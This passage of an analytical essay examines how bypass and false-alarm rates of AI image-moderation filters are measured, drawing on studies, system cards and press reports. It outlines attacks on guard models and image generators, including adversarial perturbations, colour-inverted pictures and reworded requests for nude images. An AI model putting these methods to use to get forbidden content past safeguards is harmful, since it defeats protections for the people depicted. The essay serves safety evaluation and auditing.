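Low transfer doesn't prove that closed filters are safe, however. Shi and colleagues prepared each picture on a single guard and weren't trying to make it transfer, whereas attacks on main models transferred much better when researchers used several stand-ins together. Closed products have also refused altered harmless pictures. In 2023, Bing Chat rejected 30 of 100 because it detected noise, though the attackers were trying to get wrong descriptions. Testing pictures prepared on several open guards against a commercial filter would answer the question, but the paper doesn't include such a test.

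Because the transfer rate is low, a service could defend against these pictures by sending every blocked picture to a second guard with a different encoder and rejecting it only if both block it. This would clear nearly all the pictures in this study, but the service would miss more violations. If each guard misses 10% of violating pictures and their mistakes are independent, the pair would miss 19%. An attacker who knew both guards could also make harmless pictures that both would block.

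Shi and colleagues call the alterations imperceptible. They support this with example pictures and LPIPS, a measure that compares how a trained neural network represents two images and gives 0 if they are identical. The average distance was 0.21 at 8/255 and 0.31 at 16/255. The researchers consider these low, but they report neither a test of whether people could see a difference nor the distance for random noise of the same strength. Distances this large cast doubt on the claim that the pictures are "visually indistinguishable" from the originals, especially at 16/255, the limit used for the main results. The attack can still work if the changes are visible, because someone who downloads a slightly grainy photograph of a van has no original to compare it with and no reason to be suspicious.

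The attacker also needs people to use the altered pictures. If a service received a million harmless uploads a day and one in 10,000 was an altered picture, the attack would block about 83 uploads a day at a success rate of 82.8%. A filter with an ordinary false-alarm rate of 1% would block about 10,000 others without any attack. Ordinary over-blocking is likely to be the larger problem for most services, though an attacker could do more damage by altering a picture that many people need, such as a popular template or a widely shared news photograph.

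### Ordinary over-blocking

The guards blocked at most 0.4% of the study's unaltered pictures, but this figure doesn't show how often ordinary false alarms occur, because the researchers had selected pictures that Llama Guard 3 Vision passed and replaced any request that caused a false alarm. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *0%, 45%, or 99%* that this design isolates the effect of the attack but removes ordinary false alarms from the count.

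One paper tested guard models on harmless text requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. It reports that the guards blocked 76% to 81% of the hardest requests, but this range doesn't cover every guard. The paper's scores imply that WildGuard, an open text filter, blocked 78% of the hardest requests and 13% of ordinary harmless ones, while the text-only version of Llama Guard 3 blocked about 10% and 1%.

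When the researchers put the text of the requests in a picture, neither guard blocked any of them, harmless or harmful, because a text-only filter never receives the picture. A false-alarm rate of zero may therefore mean only that the filter isn't checking anything.

The best evidence on commercial services also concerns text. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent over five million queries to five moderation services between March and August 2024. They used four collections of hateful and harmless writing: long reader comments (Civil Comments), short posts (HateXplain), posts containing stereotypes (SBIC) and mostly machine-written sentences with implied hate (ToxiGen). The table shows the share of harmless texts that each service flagged.

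| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 44.2% | 12.9% | 7.2% |
| Google text moderation | 58.4% | 76.8% | 50.3% | 39.1% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 61.2% | 32.0% | 16.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 5.6% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 42.3% | 21.8% | 1.2% |

These rates overstate how often the filters flag harmless text in ordinary traffic. Harmless texts in such collections often mention minorities or contain slurs, which makes them harder to judge than a typical comment. Some labels are also doubtful. When the researchers read a sample of the false alarms, they judged about 10% of OpenAI's and 13% of Perspective's to be hateful.

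All five services relied heavily on words for groups of people, so they often flagged neutral statements about gay, Jewish, Muslim or Black people, as well as replies that argued against hate. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Replacing a word for a majority group with a word for gay people raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. A vendor that reports only an average false-alarm rate would hide these differences between groups. The people who lose the most posts to removal belong to the groups that a hate filter is supposed to protect. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which wrongful removals led disabled users to censor themselves or leave.

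No comparable audit of false alarms by commercial image filters appears to exist. Alecci and colleagues note that audits of commercial moderation have mostly covered text, and their own study counts only changes from unsafe to safe. Their pornographic pictures came from a collection that also contains harmless ones, so a repeat of the study could measure false alarms as well. Borderline pictures would be the most useful to include. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues at Apple, 2026) reports that existing approaches fail to separate borderline content from clearly unsafe content, so they block too much or refuse too little.

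### Tuning a filter only against bypasses

A vendor that measures only bypasses can improve its results by blocking more of everything. In Hartmann and colleagues' audit, Google's service missed 1.8% of the hateful reader comments but flagged 58.4% of the harmless ones. Perspective flagged 1.2% of the harmless ToxiGen sentences but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. In Zhang, Guan and colleagues' tests of defences for Google's Gemini models, the setup with the best safety score refused 74% to 100% of comparable harmless requests.

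Lowering a filter's threshold reduces missed content but causes more false alarms, and it also makes it easier for an attacker to cause them deliberately. If a harmless beach photograph scores 0.35 and the threshold is 0.7, an attacker has to raise the score by 0.35 to get it blocked. If the vendor lowers the threshold to 0.4 to catch more altered pornography, the attacker has to raise the score by only 0.05.

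Adversarial training can cause a similar problem if the developer alters only violating pictures. Every altered picture is then labelled "unsafe", so the filter can learn to treat the alteration itself as a sign of a violation. It would catch more bypass attempts, but it would also block harmless pictures with similar noise, whether the noise came from an attacker or a cheap camera. The developer can avoid this by including altered harmless pictures labelled "safe", and can check for it by testing, at the same threshold, how often altered violating pictures pass and how often altered harmless ones are blocked.

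## What a reported bypass rate measures

A bypass rate depends not only on the filter but also on the choices researchers make in measuring it and on other parts of the product, which may have caused some of the refusals. Two careful teams could therefore test the same product in the same week and publish very different rates.

### Which component refused

When a chatbot declines to edit a photo, the user often sees the same message whether a filter or the main model blocked the request.

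An outsider who sees only the outcome has one number and several unknowns. Suppose an upload filter blocks a share *b* of violating pictures and the main model refuses a share *r* of the rest:

share that gets through = (1 − *b*)(1 − *r*)

A product lets 10% of the pictures through if *b* is 80% and *r* is 50%, or if *b* is 50% and *r* is 80%. An attack that defeats the filter completely raises the rate to 50% in the first case but only 20% in the second.

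Error codes can help show where a request was blocked. Google's developer interface returns a reason when it fails to produce a picture, and customers discuss these reasons on the company's forum. In *Nano Banana Pro suddenly blocking non-NSFW ecommerce underwear images with IMAGE_SAFETY error*, an underwear seller complains that prompts that used to work now fail, and that Google's image generator rejects the product photographs at the last stage. That suggests a check on the finished picture. *Nano Banana is unusable because of the new safety filters* reports the code IMAGE_OTHER for a harmless prompt, which reveals almost nothing. The interface can also return a likelihood of harm for each category. In *Safety Filters not working for gemini-2.5-flash-image*, Yash0314 got "negligible" for sexual content and wondered whether the filter was working. If an explicit picture came back with that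 rating, it would suggest that the filter had missed it, provided the rating covers the picture as well as the request. These complaints are unverified, but they show what kinds of evidence customers get.

Timing is another clue. If a product normally takes 20 seconds to draw a picture and refuses within one second, it can't have checked a finished picture. A slow refusal is harder to interpret, because the service may just be busy.

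A tester can also change one part of the request at a time:

| Change | Result | Likely source of the original refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Same picture, harmless request | Still refused | Upload filter, or a main model that avoids such pictures |
| Same request, harmless picture | Still refused | Text filter or main model |
| Either change | Accepted | A check on picture and request together, or the output filter |

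Each row still leaves two candidates. Repeating the request may distinguish them, since a simple classifier gives the same file the same score every time, while a main model may answer differently on another try. But this doesn't work for ChatGPT's image generator, where language models also do the filtering and their decisions may vary between tries.

Some vendors let developers change the strictness of moderation. OpenAI's GPT Image models, for example, have a default setting called "auto" and a much more permissive one called "low" (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, *RISE*, 2026). If a request repeatedly fails on "auto" and succeeds on "low", moderation probably caused the failures. Most consumer apps offer no such setting. According to *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks* (2026), the filters inside a proprietary product "cannot be disabled or enumerated", so an outsider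 may not know how many there are.

To attribute a result to a filter with confidence, researchers build their own test system. Kharlapenko and colleagues combined an open image generator, FLUX.2, with OpenAI's moderation service and collected pictures at two thresholds for sexual content. At the lenient threshold of 0.85, 51 of 1,444 attempts (3.5%) produced a violating picture, compared with 3 of 1,550 (0.2%) at the strict threshold of 0.05. The generator was the same in both tests, so the filter almost certainly caused the drop.

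Some commercial products share a component, which allows a partial comparison of the rest. Help Net Security's *How AI image tools can be tricked into making political propaganda* (2026) describes a study of three OpenAI chat models that all used the image generator gpt-image-1. Reworded requests for political pictures of public figures succeeded in up to 86%, 76% and 68% of cases, depending on the chat model. The shared generator can't easily explain these differences, which could come from the chat models' refusals, the filters around them, or both.

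### The choices behind a percentage

Kharlapenko has warned that safety tests for image generators have no agreed minimum standards, according to the news site Infobae. Researchers decide for themselves which items to count, whose label to trust, how to define success, how many tries to allow and who judges the result.

A reported bypass rate can depend more on its denominator than on the attack. Suppose an image generator refuses 90 of 100 forbidden requests and draws a forbidden picture for five of the other ten. Its failure rate is 5% of requests or 50% of pictures. Alice, a company that sells AI safety services, advertised a 2026 benchmark of 14 image generators by saying that half of all outputs were unsafe and that high refusal rates hid unsafe images. Counting only outputs exposes a product that refuses often but produces unsafe images when it doesn't refuse, but it also makes a product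 that refuses almost everything look more dangerous to the public than it is.

All 240 requests in the political-image study were blocked in their plain form, so its successes don't include requests that would have passed anyway. Many studies similarly count only items that the filter blocked at the start. This method assumes that every initial block was correct. If a filter wrongly blocks a painted nude and then passes an edited copy, the study records a bypass even though the copy should have passed.

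"Success" can mean that an item passed the filter or that the system produced forbidden content. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports one configuration in which 80% of the altered requests passed the filter, but only 54% produced an unsafe picture on the first try.

The main studies in this field made these choices:

| Study | Items counted | Success | Tries per item | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, toxicity filter | 100 violating pictures, with no unaltered baseline | Bard lets the picture through | One altered version | The researchers |
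| Alecci and colleagues | Pictures the service flagged unedited | Verdict changes to "safe" | One version per edit | The service itself |
| *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, searches | Pictures the service flagged unaltered | Verdict changes completely | Up to thousands of queries | The service itself |
| Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich | 100 versions of 10 blocked pictures | Detector passes it, or generator edits it | One per version | The detector, or the researchers |
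| Chi and colleagues | 100 harmful conversations, including ones already missed | Guard answers "safe" | One optimised picture | The guard itself |
| Shi and colleagues | Harmless pictures and requests that the guard passed | Guard answers "unsafe" | Ten requests per picture | The guard itself |
| Qu and colleagues | Hidden messages that people could read | Filter doesn't flag the picture | One | The filter itself |
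| Li and colleagues | Harmful messages that people could read | Model labels the picture safe | One | The model itself |
| Jia and colleagues | Pairs of pictures | Model describes the chosen picture | One | A language model |
| Kharlapenko and colleagues | Text requests | At least one picture is explicit | Three pictures | Gemini, then people |

Rates in different rows are rarely comparable. The Bard study's 36% and Alecci and colleagues' 44% (for inverted pictures on Rekognition) both measure how often forbidden pictures got past a filter, but only the 44% excludes pictures that would have passed unaltered. Shi and colleagues' 82.8% refers to harmless pictures that a guard blocked, which is a different kind of failure. Jia and colleagues' rates measure wrong descriptions by main models, not filter performance.

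Comparisons within a row are safer, because Jia and colleagues used the same pairs on every model and Alecci and colleagues sent the same pictures to all three services. The denominators in Alecci and colleagues' study still differ slightly, because the services flagged 962, 985 and 912 of the 1,000 unedited pictures. Pictures that only one service flagged may be borderline, and so easier to get past it. All three services must have flagged at least 859 of the same pictures, and the fairest comparison would use only the pictures that all three flagged.

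### Judges that miss and judges that overcount

Researchers testing an image generator must decide whether each finished picture breaks the rules, and they often use software to do this. In *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026), for example, a picture counts as exposed if the open detector NudeNet gives any body part on a list a score of at least 0.50.

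Kharlapenko and colleagues, who work at the AI security company White Circle, checked such judges against people. Several members of their team labelled pictures as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation, and only the last label counted. In a sample of 189 pictures from OpenAI's generator DALL·E 3, they found 53 explicit ones. A judge's precision and recall determine the rate it would have reported:

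reported rate = true rate × recall / precision

The true rate in the sample was 53 / 189, or 28%.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 0.67 | 0.08 | 3% |
| InternVL2, an open multimodal model | 0.35 | 0.79 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with strict written criteria | 0.67 | 0.70 | 29% |

I calculated the last column from their figures. The researchers chose the sample to include many doubtful cases, so 28% isn't DALL·E 3's failure rate. But the same 189 pictures would give a rate of 3% or 63%, depending on which judge a study used. Gemini's figure is close only because its misses and false alarms cancel out, which won't happen in every sample because precision falls when violations are rarer.

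The problem gets worse when an attacker's software learns from the judge's scores, because it can then raise its measured success rate by finding harmless pictures that the judge mistakes for violations. Kharlapenko and colleagues ran two 2025 attack methods with their usual judges, then rescored the results with Gemini. One method's successes fell from 55 of 75 requests to 5. NudeNet had counted 17 successes in 33 requests (52%) for the other method, and the paper gives a corrected rate of 0.3%.

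That last comparison exaggerates the fall, because 0.3% means 3 pictures out of 990. Those pictures came from at most 3 of the 33 requests, so the like-for-like fall is from 52% to at most 9%. This is still large enough to support the paper's criticism of weak judges.

Three older methods that worked on over 90% of requests on open generators had no confirmed success on DALL·E 3, but a rate of 0% in 2026 doesn't prove that an earlier paper's figure was wrong when it was measured. Kharlapenko and colleagues rebuilt some of the methods from published descriptions and had to replace models that now refuse the task. OpenAI may also have blocked the old attacks in the meantime.

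A judge can also share the filter's blind spots. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* reports that image classifiers, including general models such as GPT-4o and Gemini, misclassified 4.1% to 36% of the nude and sexual pictures in a synthetic collection of 36,000 unsafe images. If the judge resembles the product's output filter, it is likely to miss the same pictures the filter missed, and the study will report too few failures. Some models also fail to return a verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused or returned an error on 261 of 582 sexual pictures, and a study that dropped those without reporting it would have changed its denominator.

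People disagree too. Researchers measure this with kappa:

κ = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

where *A* is how often people agree and *E* is how often they would agree by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For nudity, kappa was 0.46 to 0.57, and for hateful pictures only 0.24. The labellers belonged to the team that designed the attack, had little written guidance and knew what kind of material to expect. Outside labellers might have set the line elsewhere.

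Where there were too many flagged pictures to review, Kharlapenko and colleagues multiplied the judge's rate by its precision, the share of flagged pictures that were real violations. On Google's Nano Banana 2, this lowered the rate for self-injury from 50.5% to 47.0% and the rate for graphic violence from 54.9% to 20.9%, because the judge's precision was 93% for self-injury but only 38% for violence. The correction probably lowers the violence rate too much, because a request counts if any of its three pictures is a violation. If the judge flags two pictures, each with an independent 38% chance of being a real violation, there is a 62% chance that at least one is.

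### Sampling error

A test of 100 pictures is a sample of all the pictures someone might have tried, and another 100 would have given a somewhat different rate. A 95% confidence interval shows how different. For a rate *p* in a sample of *n*, the Wilson interval, which works well for rates close to zero, runs from one to the other value of

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

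with *z* = 1.96. If an attack gets 36 of 100 pictures past a filter, as in the Bard toxicity test, the interval runs from about 27% to 46%. With 4 of 100, as in one of the Bard face tests, it runs from about 2% to 10%. The second interval is narrower in percentage points but wider relative to the rate, since its upper end is about six times its lower end. A vendor that cut a failure rate from 4% to 2% could not show it with 100 pictures.

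If all *n* bypass attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, as a rule of thumb. That is 3% after 100 failures and 0.3% after 1,000.

The formula assumes that the items are independent, which altered versions of one picture aren't. Zhang and colleagues got all 100 of their altered pictures past two nudity detectors. Treating the pictures as 100 separate tests would give a lower limit of 96%, but they came from only ten photographs. If all ten versions of a photograph get the same result, the sample is effectively 10 out of 10, and the lower limit drops to 72%.

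When two products receive the same pictures, comparing a separate confidence interval for each wastes information. A paired test such as McNemar's uses only the pictures on which the products differ, because pictures that fool both products or neither don't show which is better. Bard misdescribed 22 of the 100 altered pictures and Bing Chat misdescribed 26. A reader can't run the paired test without the results for each picture, and a gap of four pictures is weak support for calling Bard more robust.

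A confidence interval for a bypass rate accounts only for chance variation, not for an inaccurate judge, an unrepresentative set of test inputs or a filter that changed during the test.

### One success in several tries

Many products let a user press the button again. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Rate on one try | At least one success in three |
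|---|---|
| 1% | 3% |
| 5% | 14% |
| 10% | 27% |
| 30% | 66% |

A study that allows three tries can report almost three times the bypass rate of a study that allows one, even with the same attack on the same filter.

In practice, repeated tries usually aren't independent, because some requests nearly always work and others never do. In the configuration from *Mind the Gap*, success rose from 54% on one try to 59% on four, whereas independent tries would have brought it to 96%. One of the reruns by Kharlapenko and colleagues shows the same pattern. It tried five rewordings of each of 75 requests, and 2.9% of the tries, about 11, produced violating pictures. If those successes had been spread at random, they would have come from about ten different requests, but they came from five.

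A success rate per request and a success rate per picture cannot be converted exactly into each other. If 13.3% of requests succeed at least once in three tries, the rate per picture is between 4.4% (if each successful request yields one violating picture) and 13.3% (if each yields three). If the tries were independent, it would be about 4.7%.

Which rate is more useful depends on the harm. Someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate can keep trying and needs only one success, so the success rate over several tries better reflects the risk. A platform that wants to know how many forbidden pictures its generator produces needs the rate per picture.

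### White Circle's tests in autumn 2026

White Circle's September 2026 preprint reports tests of image generators from OpenAI and Google with automatically written requests for female nudity. The team sent each request three times and counted it as successful if at least one of the three pictures was explicit, judged first by Gemini's score and then by human review.

| Product | Successful by Gemini's score | Confirmed by people |
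|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 24.4% | 13.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 15.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-Image-2, default moderation | 5.1% | 3.3% |

The bypass rate was 13% of requests, with three attempts per request, and only on DALL·E 3, the oldest of the three models. Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* and Infobae both reported it as success in about 13% of attempts. According to takoekino.pro's *GPT Image 2 от OpenAI против Nano Banana 2 от Google* (2026), OpenAI planned to switch DALL·E 3 off on 12 May 2026, months before the news reports.

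The confirmed rates also come from the second of two phases, in which the software reused the best approaches it had found in the first. For DALL·E 3, the confirmed rate was 5.2% in the search phase and 13.3% in the second. Each picture takes one call to the product, so at three pictures per request, the budgets of 2,500 and 1,500 calls correspond to about 833 and 500 requests, and the rate over both phases is about 8%. The 13.3% rate applies to an attacker who already has the best approaches, while the rate for one who has to find them first is closer to 8%.

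After these tests, OpenAI and Google released newer generators, and White Circle tested those as well. Press reports give the results. EURweb, citing the site Startup Fortune, reports the following rates under the same any-of-three rule:

| Older product | Success | Newer product | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 | 9.5% | Nano Banana 2.1 | 20.7% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 3.3% | GPT-Image-2.5-Flare | 7.8% |

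Both rates more than doubled. If each figure rests on about 500 requests, as the older ones do, simple sampling error is an unlikely explanation. The 95% interval for the increase would be about 7 to 16 percentage points for Google and 2 to 7 for OpenAI. But the requests in the second phase came from only five approaches, and requests from the same approach tend to succeed or fail together. The usual correction for such groups is

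effective sample = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where *m* is the size of each group and ρ measures how alike its members are. With 100 requests per approach and an invented ρ of 0.05, 500 requests are worth about 84 independent ones. Google's increase would then only just exceed chance, and OpenAI's would not. Two long runs on White Circle's own unchanged test system also gave different rates, 4.6% and 5.6%, which is a reminder that some movement occurs without any new version.

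Suppose the increases are real. They still don't show that the filters got worse, because three things together determine the result: the share of requests that the product accepts, the share of those for which the generator draws what was asked, and the share of forbidden pictures that the output filter misses. With invented values, and leaving the three tries aside:

older product: 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 9.6%

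newer product: 0.60 × 0.86 × 0.40 = 20.6%

A reported bypass rate can rise when the image generator improves, even if the filter stays the same. A generator that follows instructions better produces the prohibited image more often, so the filter has more images to catch and misses more of them. TechRadar's *I tested Google Gemini's new Nano Banana 2.1 image generator against ChatGPT* lists better instruction-following among that version's promised improvements.

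White Circle offered a similar explanation to the press. It also suggested that the companies may have prioritized capability over safeguards. Watson notes that neither idea has been proven, and EURweb reports that the study doesn't determine the cause. The attack may also have changed, since the paper explains that approaches found on one product can give the search a head start on the next. If White Circle did this with the newer generators, it was better prepared to attack them than it had been for the older ones. OpenAI and Google didn't initially answer questions about the results.

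Attributing a change in the bypass rate to the filter would require running the old and new filters on the same pictures, or putting both generators behind the same filter. Only the vendors can do this. The products also keep changing. A 4 December 2026 comparison by the design company Linearity, *GPT Image 2.6 vs Seedream 5.5 vs Nano Banana*, already used version 2.6 of OpenAI's generators.

### What OpenAI reports about the same products

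OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* contains the company's own test of Flare, of a second model called Sunburst, and of the previous version, ChatGPT Images 2.0. OpenAI sent each a fixed set of requests designed to produce violating pictures, and software sorted the results. For sexual content, the two sets of figures point in opposite directions:

| Test | Previous version | Flare |
|---|---|---|
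| White Circle, nudity | 3.3% | 7.8% |
| OpenAI, sexual content | 2.07% | 1.04% |

White Circle's and OpenAI's findings could both be right. White Circle's software adapted its requests to each product, while OpenAI used a fixed set, and a vendor can improve its results on a fixed set even as new attacks get easier. White Circle also used developer interfaces, whereas OpenAI tested what it calls its end-to-end safety system, which may include refusals by the chat model that developers don't get. The two may also define a violation differently.

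OpenAI's improvement also rests on very few pictures. The card doesn't state the number of requests, but its percentages for sexual content are consistent with 193 requests, which produced four violating pictures with the previous version, two with Flare and one with Sunburst. OpenAI applied McNemar's test and says that no difference in the share of unsafe pictures shown was statistically significant. With so few failures, the test would have given a *p*-value of 0.125, above the usual limit of 0.05, even if Sunburst had shown no violating pictures. The perfect score for extremism seems to come from only 39 requests, so it is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9%.

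The card gives separate figures for requests that led to a safe picture, requests that the safeguards blocked, and violating pictures that a user would have seen. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

| Sunburst | Safe picture | Blocked | Violating picture shown | Shown, as a share of blocked and shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 5% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 0.6% |
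| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 4% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 22% |

Sexual content and violence have similar failure rates for different reasons. The safeguards blocked most of the sexual requests, while most of the violent ones produced harmless pictures. If the safeguards failed, far more sexual pictures than violent ones would presumably get through. For wrongdoing, the failure rate is under 3%, but it rises to more than a fifth when requests that produced harmless pictures are excluded. The higher figure only roughly measures how often the safeguards miss harmful pictures, because some of the blocked requests might have produced harmless ones.

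"Blocked" combines refusals before generation with blocks on inputs and on finished pictures, so the card doesn't show which layer stopped a request. OpenAI also doesn't report how many tries each request got or how the product handles an attacker who adapts. The card gives no false-alarm rate, since every request was meant to break a rule. It also gives no separate rate for uploaded pictures. It puts "image-based requests" into a category called "Other", together with religious satire, fabricated pictures of real people and jailbreak attempts, so a reader can't tell how the product would treat a photograph with an adversarial perturbation.

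The company warns that its automatic labels may contain errors, and that the results apply only to these safeguards and this fixed set of requests, which isn't typical of ordinary use. Infobae quotes White Circle's founder, Denis Shilov, complaining that the laboratories test their own safety, publish their own results and set their own standards. His company works in AI security and has an interest in finding failures, so neither its figures nor the laboratories' come from a neutral party.

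OpenAI tests the whole product because it wants to measure real harm. According to the card, the company studied how harms occur in production and moved from matching content against a list of categories to judging outcomes. This makes sense because a forbidden upload that one filter misses does no harm if the generator then produces a harmless image or a later check blocks the output. Adding up the failures of individual filters would overstate the danger, and tuning each filter to miss nothing would block many harmless requests for little gain.

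But a whole-product rate is of little use to a developer who buys only the moderation service, or to anyone who wants to know what happens when one layer fails. It can also improve because the generator got worse at drawing what people ask for. OpenAI evidently measures single filters too, since the card reports that the monitor for biological risks has recall and precision comparable to those of the company's text systems, though it gives neither number.

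## Who may test a vendor's filter, and with what access

OpenAI can test each of ChatGPT's filters separately, while an outsider usually learns only whether the whole product refused. Testers with more access can make stronger claims. Vendors mostly decide who gets that access, but a European regulator can now order some vendors to provide access to their systems. Criminal law also restricts some tests, even if the vendor would allow them.

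### What each kind of access can show

| Access | What a tester can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | That the product failed on certain inputs on a certain date | Which component failed |
| An interface that returns scores | How misses and false alarms change with the threshold | Whether the vendor's own apps use the same filter and settings |
| A frozen version | Whether another team gets the same result | How the current version behaves |
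| The filter without the main model | How often the filter itself is wrong | Whether its misses lead to harm |
| The filter's weights | How well it withstands an attacker who has them | Whether a better attack exists |
| Logs of real traffic | How often it fails in ordinary use | How well it would withstand a new attack |

A tester needs little access to prove that a filter fails. If a public image generator repeatedly undresses people in uploaded photographs, anyone can conclude that its safeguards failed without knowing how the filters work. Proving that a filter is reliable is much harder, because a tester who can't get a picture past it may have used a weak attack.

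Access to a filter's weights can greatly change the result of a test. In Shi and colleagues' work on guard models, an attack on LLaVA-Guard succeeded 0.9% of the time when they prepared it on Llama Guard 3 Vision, and 79.2% of the time when they used LLaVA-Guard's own weights. A tester without those weights could have concluded in good faith that LLaVA-Guard was nearly immune. The higher figure is the realistic one for a filter that anyone can download, and for a closed filter it would show how much the vendor depends on keeping the weights secret.

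A vendor may also update a filter in the middle of a test. A tester who can't get a frozen version can resend a few control pictures every day. If the filter normally gives the same file the same score and those scores change, the vendor has probably changed something, and the tester shouldn't average the earlier and later results. Unchanged scores are weaker evidence that the filter is the same, since an update may not affect those few pictures.

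Only logs can show how often a filter fails in ordinary use. Suppose a platform's filter blocks 10,000 of a day's million uploads, and 7,000 of those really broke the rules. To estimate what the filter missed, reviewers check a random 10,000 of the 990,000 pictures it allowed. They find ten violations, which suggests about 990 in total. The filter's recall is then

7,000 / (7,000 + 990) ≈ 88%

Ten is a small number, so the 95% interval for the recall runs from about 79% to 93%. Outsiders can't do this calculation, however many test pictures they have, because only the platform knows what people upload. But the calculation requires reviewers to look at 10,000 private pictures, nearly all of them innocent, so a vendor has good reason not to share its logs with everyone who asks.

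Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that a rigorous audit needs more than a system's outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and lists its advantages: the vendor reveals little, the auditor can try new inputs, and the method works on any kind of model. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more access. The two positions are compatible, because the minimum for an informative audit may not be enough for a rigorous one.

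*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also claims that black-box audit results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. This claim is too strong for filters, because a developer interface may have different filters from the consumer app, and a defence against repeated queries may reject a tester's pictures for reasons unrelated to their content.

### Safe harbours and bug bounties

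A vendor may close the account of a researcher who uploads forbidden pictures, because the researcher looks like any other violator. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) propose that AI companies voluntarily make two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, would legally protect good-faith research in the public interest, provided the researchers follow established practices for disclosing vulnerabilities. The second, a technical safe harbour, would protect their accounts from termination.

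Longpre and colleagues say the most important condition is that the company should not have sole discretion over what counts as good faith. When they wrote, Meta and Anthropic both reserved that decision for themselves. Researchers have to decide whether to start a test before they know what it will find. If the company can later declare that the test was in bad faith, researchers can't rely on its promise, even if the company would never abuse that power.

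Companies also reasonably worry that anyone caught uploading forbidden pictures could claim to be a researcher. Testers could register their accounts, dates and types of picture in advance, or a university could vouch for them. However, a vendor that knows which accounts belong to testers could treat them differently. A regulator or university could hold the register instead and reveal an account's status only if the vendor tried to suspend it.

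A researcher who tests a filter by sending the same picture at 20 noise levels may need the vendor to exempt the account from query limits and defences against repeated queries, as well as keep it open. A study that relies on such an exemption measures the filter without those protections and should report the exemption.

Some companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting faults. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March, excludes jailbreaks and "general content-policy bypasses without demonstrable safety or abuse impact" (OpenAI, 2026). Getting a colour-inverted nude past a filter would probably be excluded. OpenAI may still pay, case by case, for a flaw that gives a direct path to user harm and has a specific fix.

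By that standard, some filter faults are better candidates than others. If a filter and the main model receive different versions of a transparent picture, the vendor can fix this by converting each upload once and sending the result to both. A perturbation that transfers from stand-in models is harder to fix, because the vendor may have to retrain the filter, and a new perturbation may fool the retrained one.

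The programme does accept reports of ways to evade account suspensions or controls on automated use. A researcher could therefore earn a reward for evading a ban that follows repeated blocked uploads, but not for getting a picture past the filter.

OpenAI pays for jailbreaks in at least one field, biological risk. In July, it turned that bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). To earn it, a researcher must find a universal jailbreak that defeats a challenge OpenAI defined in advance. A vendor could set up a similar challenge for image filters, with a fixed list of forbidden edits and photographs of adults who have agreed to take part.

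Even a generous bounty wouldn't replace independent measurement, because it pays researchers for finding failures. It gives them no reason to report that a filter blocked 950 of 1,000 attempts. Bounty reports help the vendor find individual faults without showing customers how common those faults are.

### Material that is illegal to make or possess

Criminal law is the main obstacle to testing safeguards against child sexual abuse material. A researcher would have to possess illegal pictures to test an upload filter directly. Testing an image generator would require asking it for such a picture, and if the safeguards failed, the test would create illegal material.

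Researchers without legal authority to handle child sexual abuse material can test a filter only with substitutes. They can check whether it blocks sexual pictures of adults and whether it recognises children in ordinary photographs. A filter that does both may still fail to block sexual images of children.

Developers face the same legal problem. The UK government warns in a policy paper that they "cannot identify when safeguards fail" or verify that their measures work. In November 2025 the government proposed changes to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers create a legal defence for authorised testers.

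The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* says ministers could authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation to test models. The foundation's reports of AI-generated abuse material rose from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* (Hanson, 2025) says the defence could also cover tests involving extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* says the aim is to test models before release and that some campaigners wanted the government to go further.

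A legal defence makes testing lawful but doesn't require companies to do it. If ministers authorise mainly AI developers, vendors will be able to test their own products more thoroughly, but outsiders still won't be able to check the results. An authorised charity could check them if the vendor gave it access and let it publish its findings.

The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026 New Offences*, a legal training course page from Datalaw. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. That offence was not yet in force in August 2026. An ordinary commercial generator isn't made for this purpose, so someone who tests one mainly risks prosecution under older laws against making or possessing the images.

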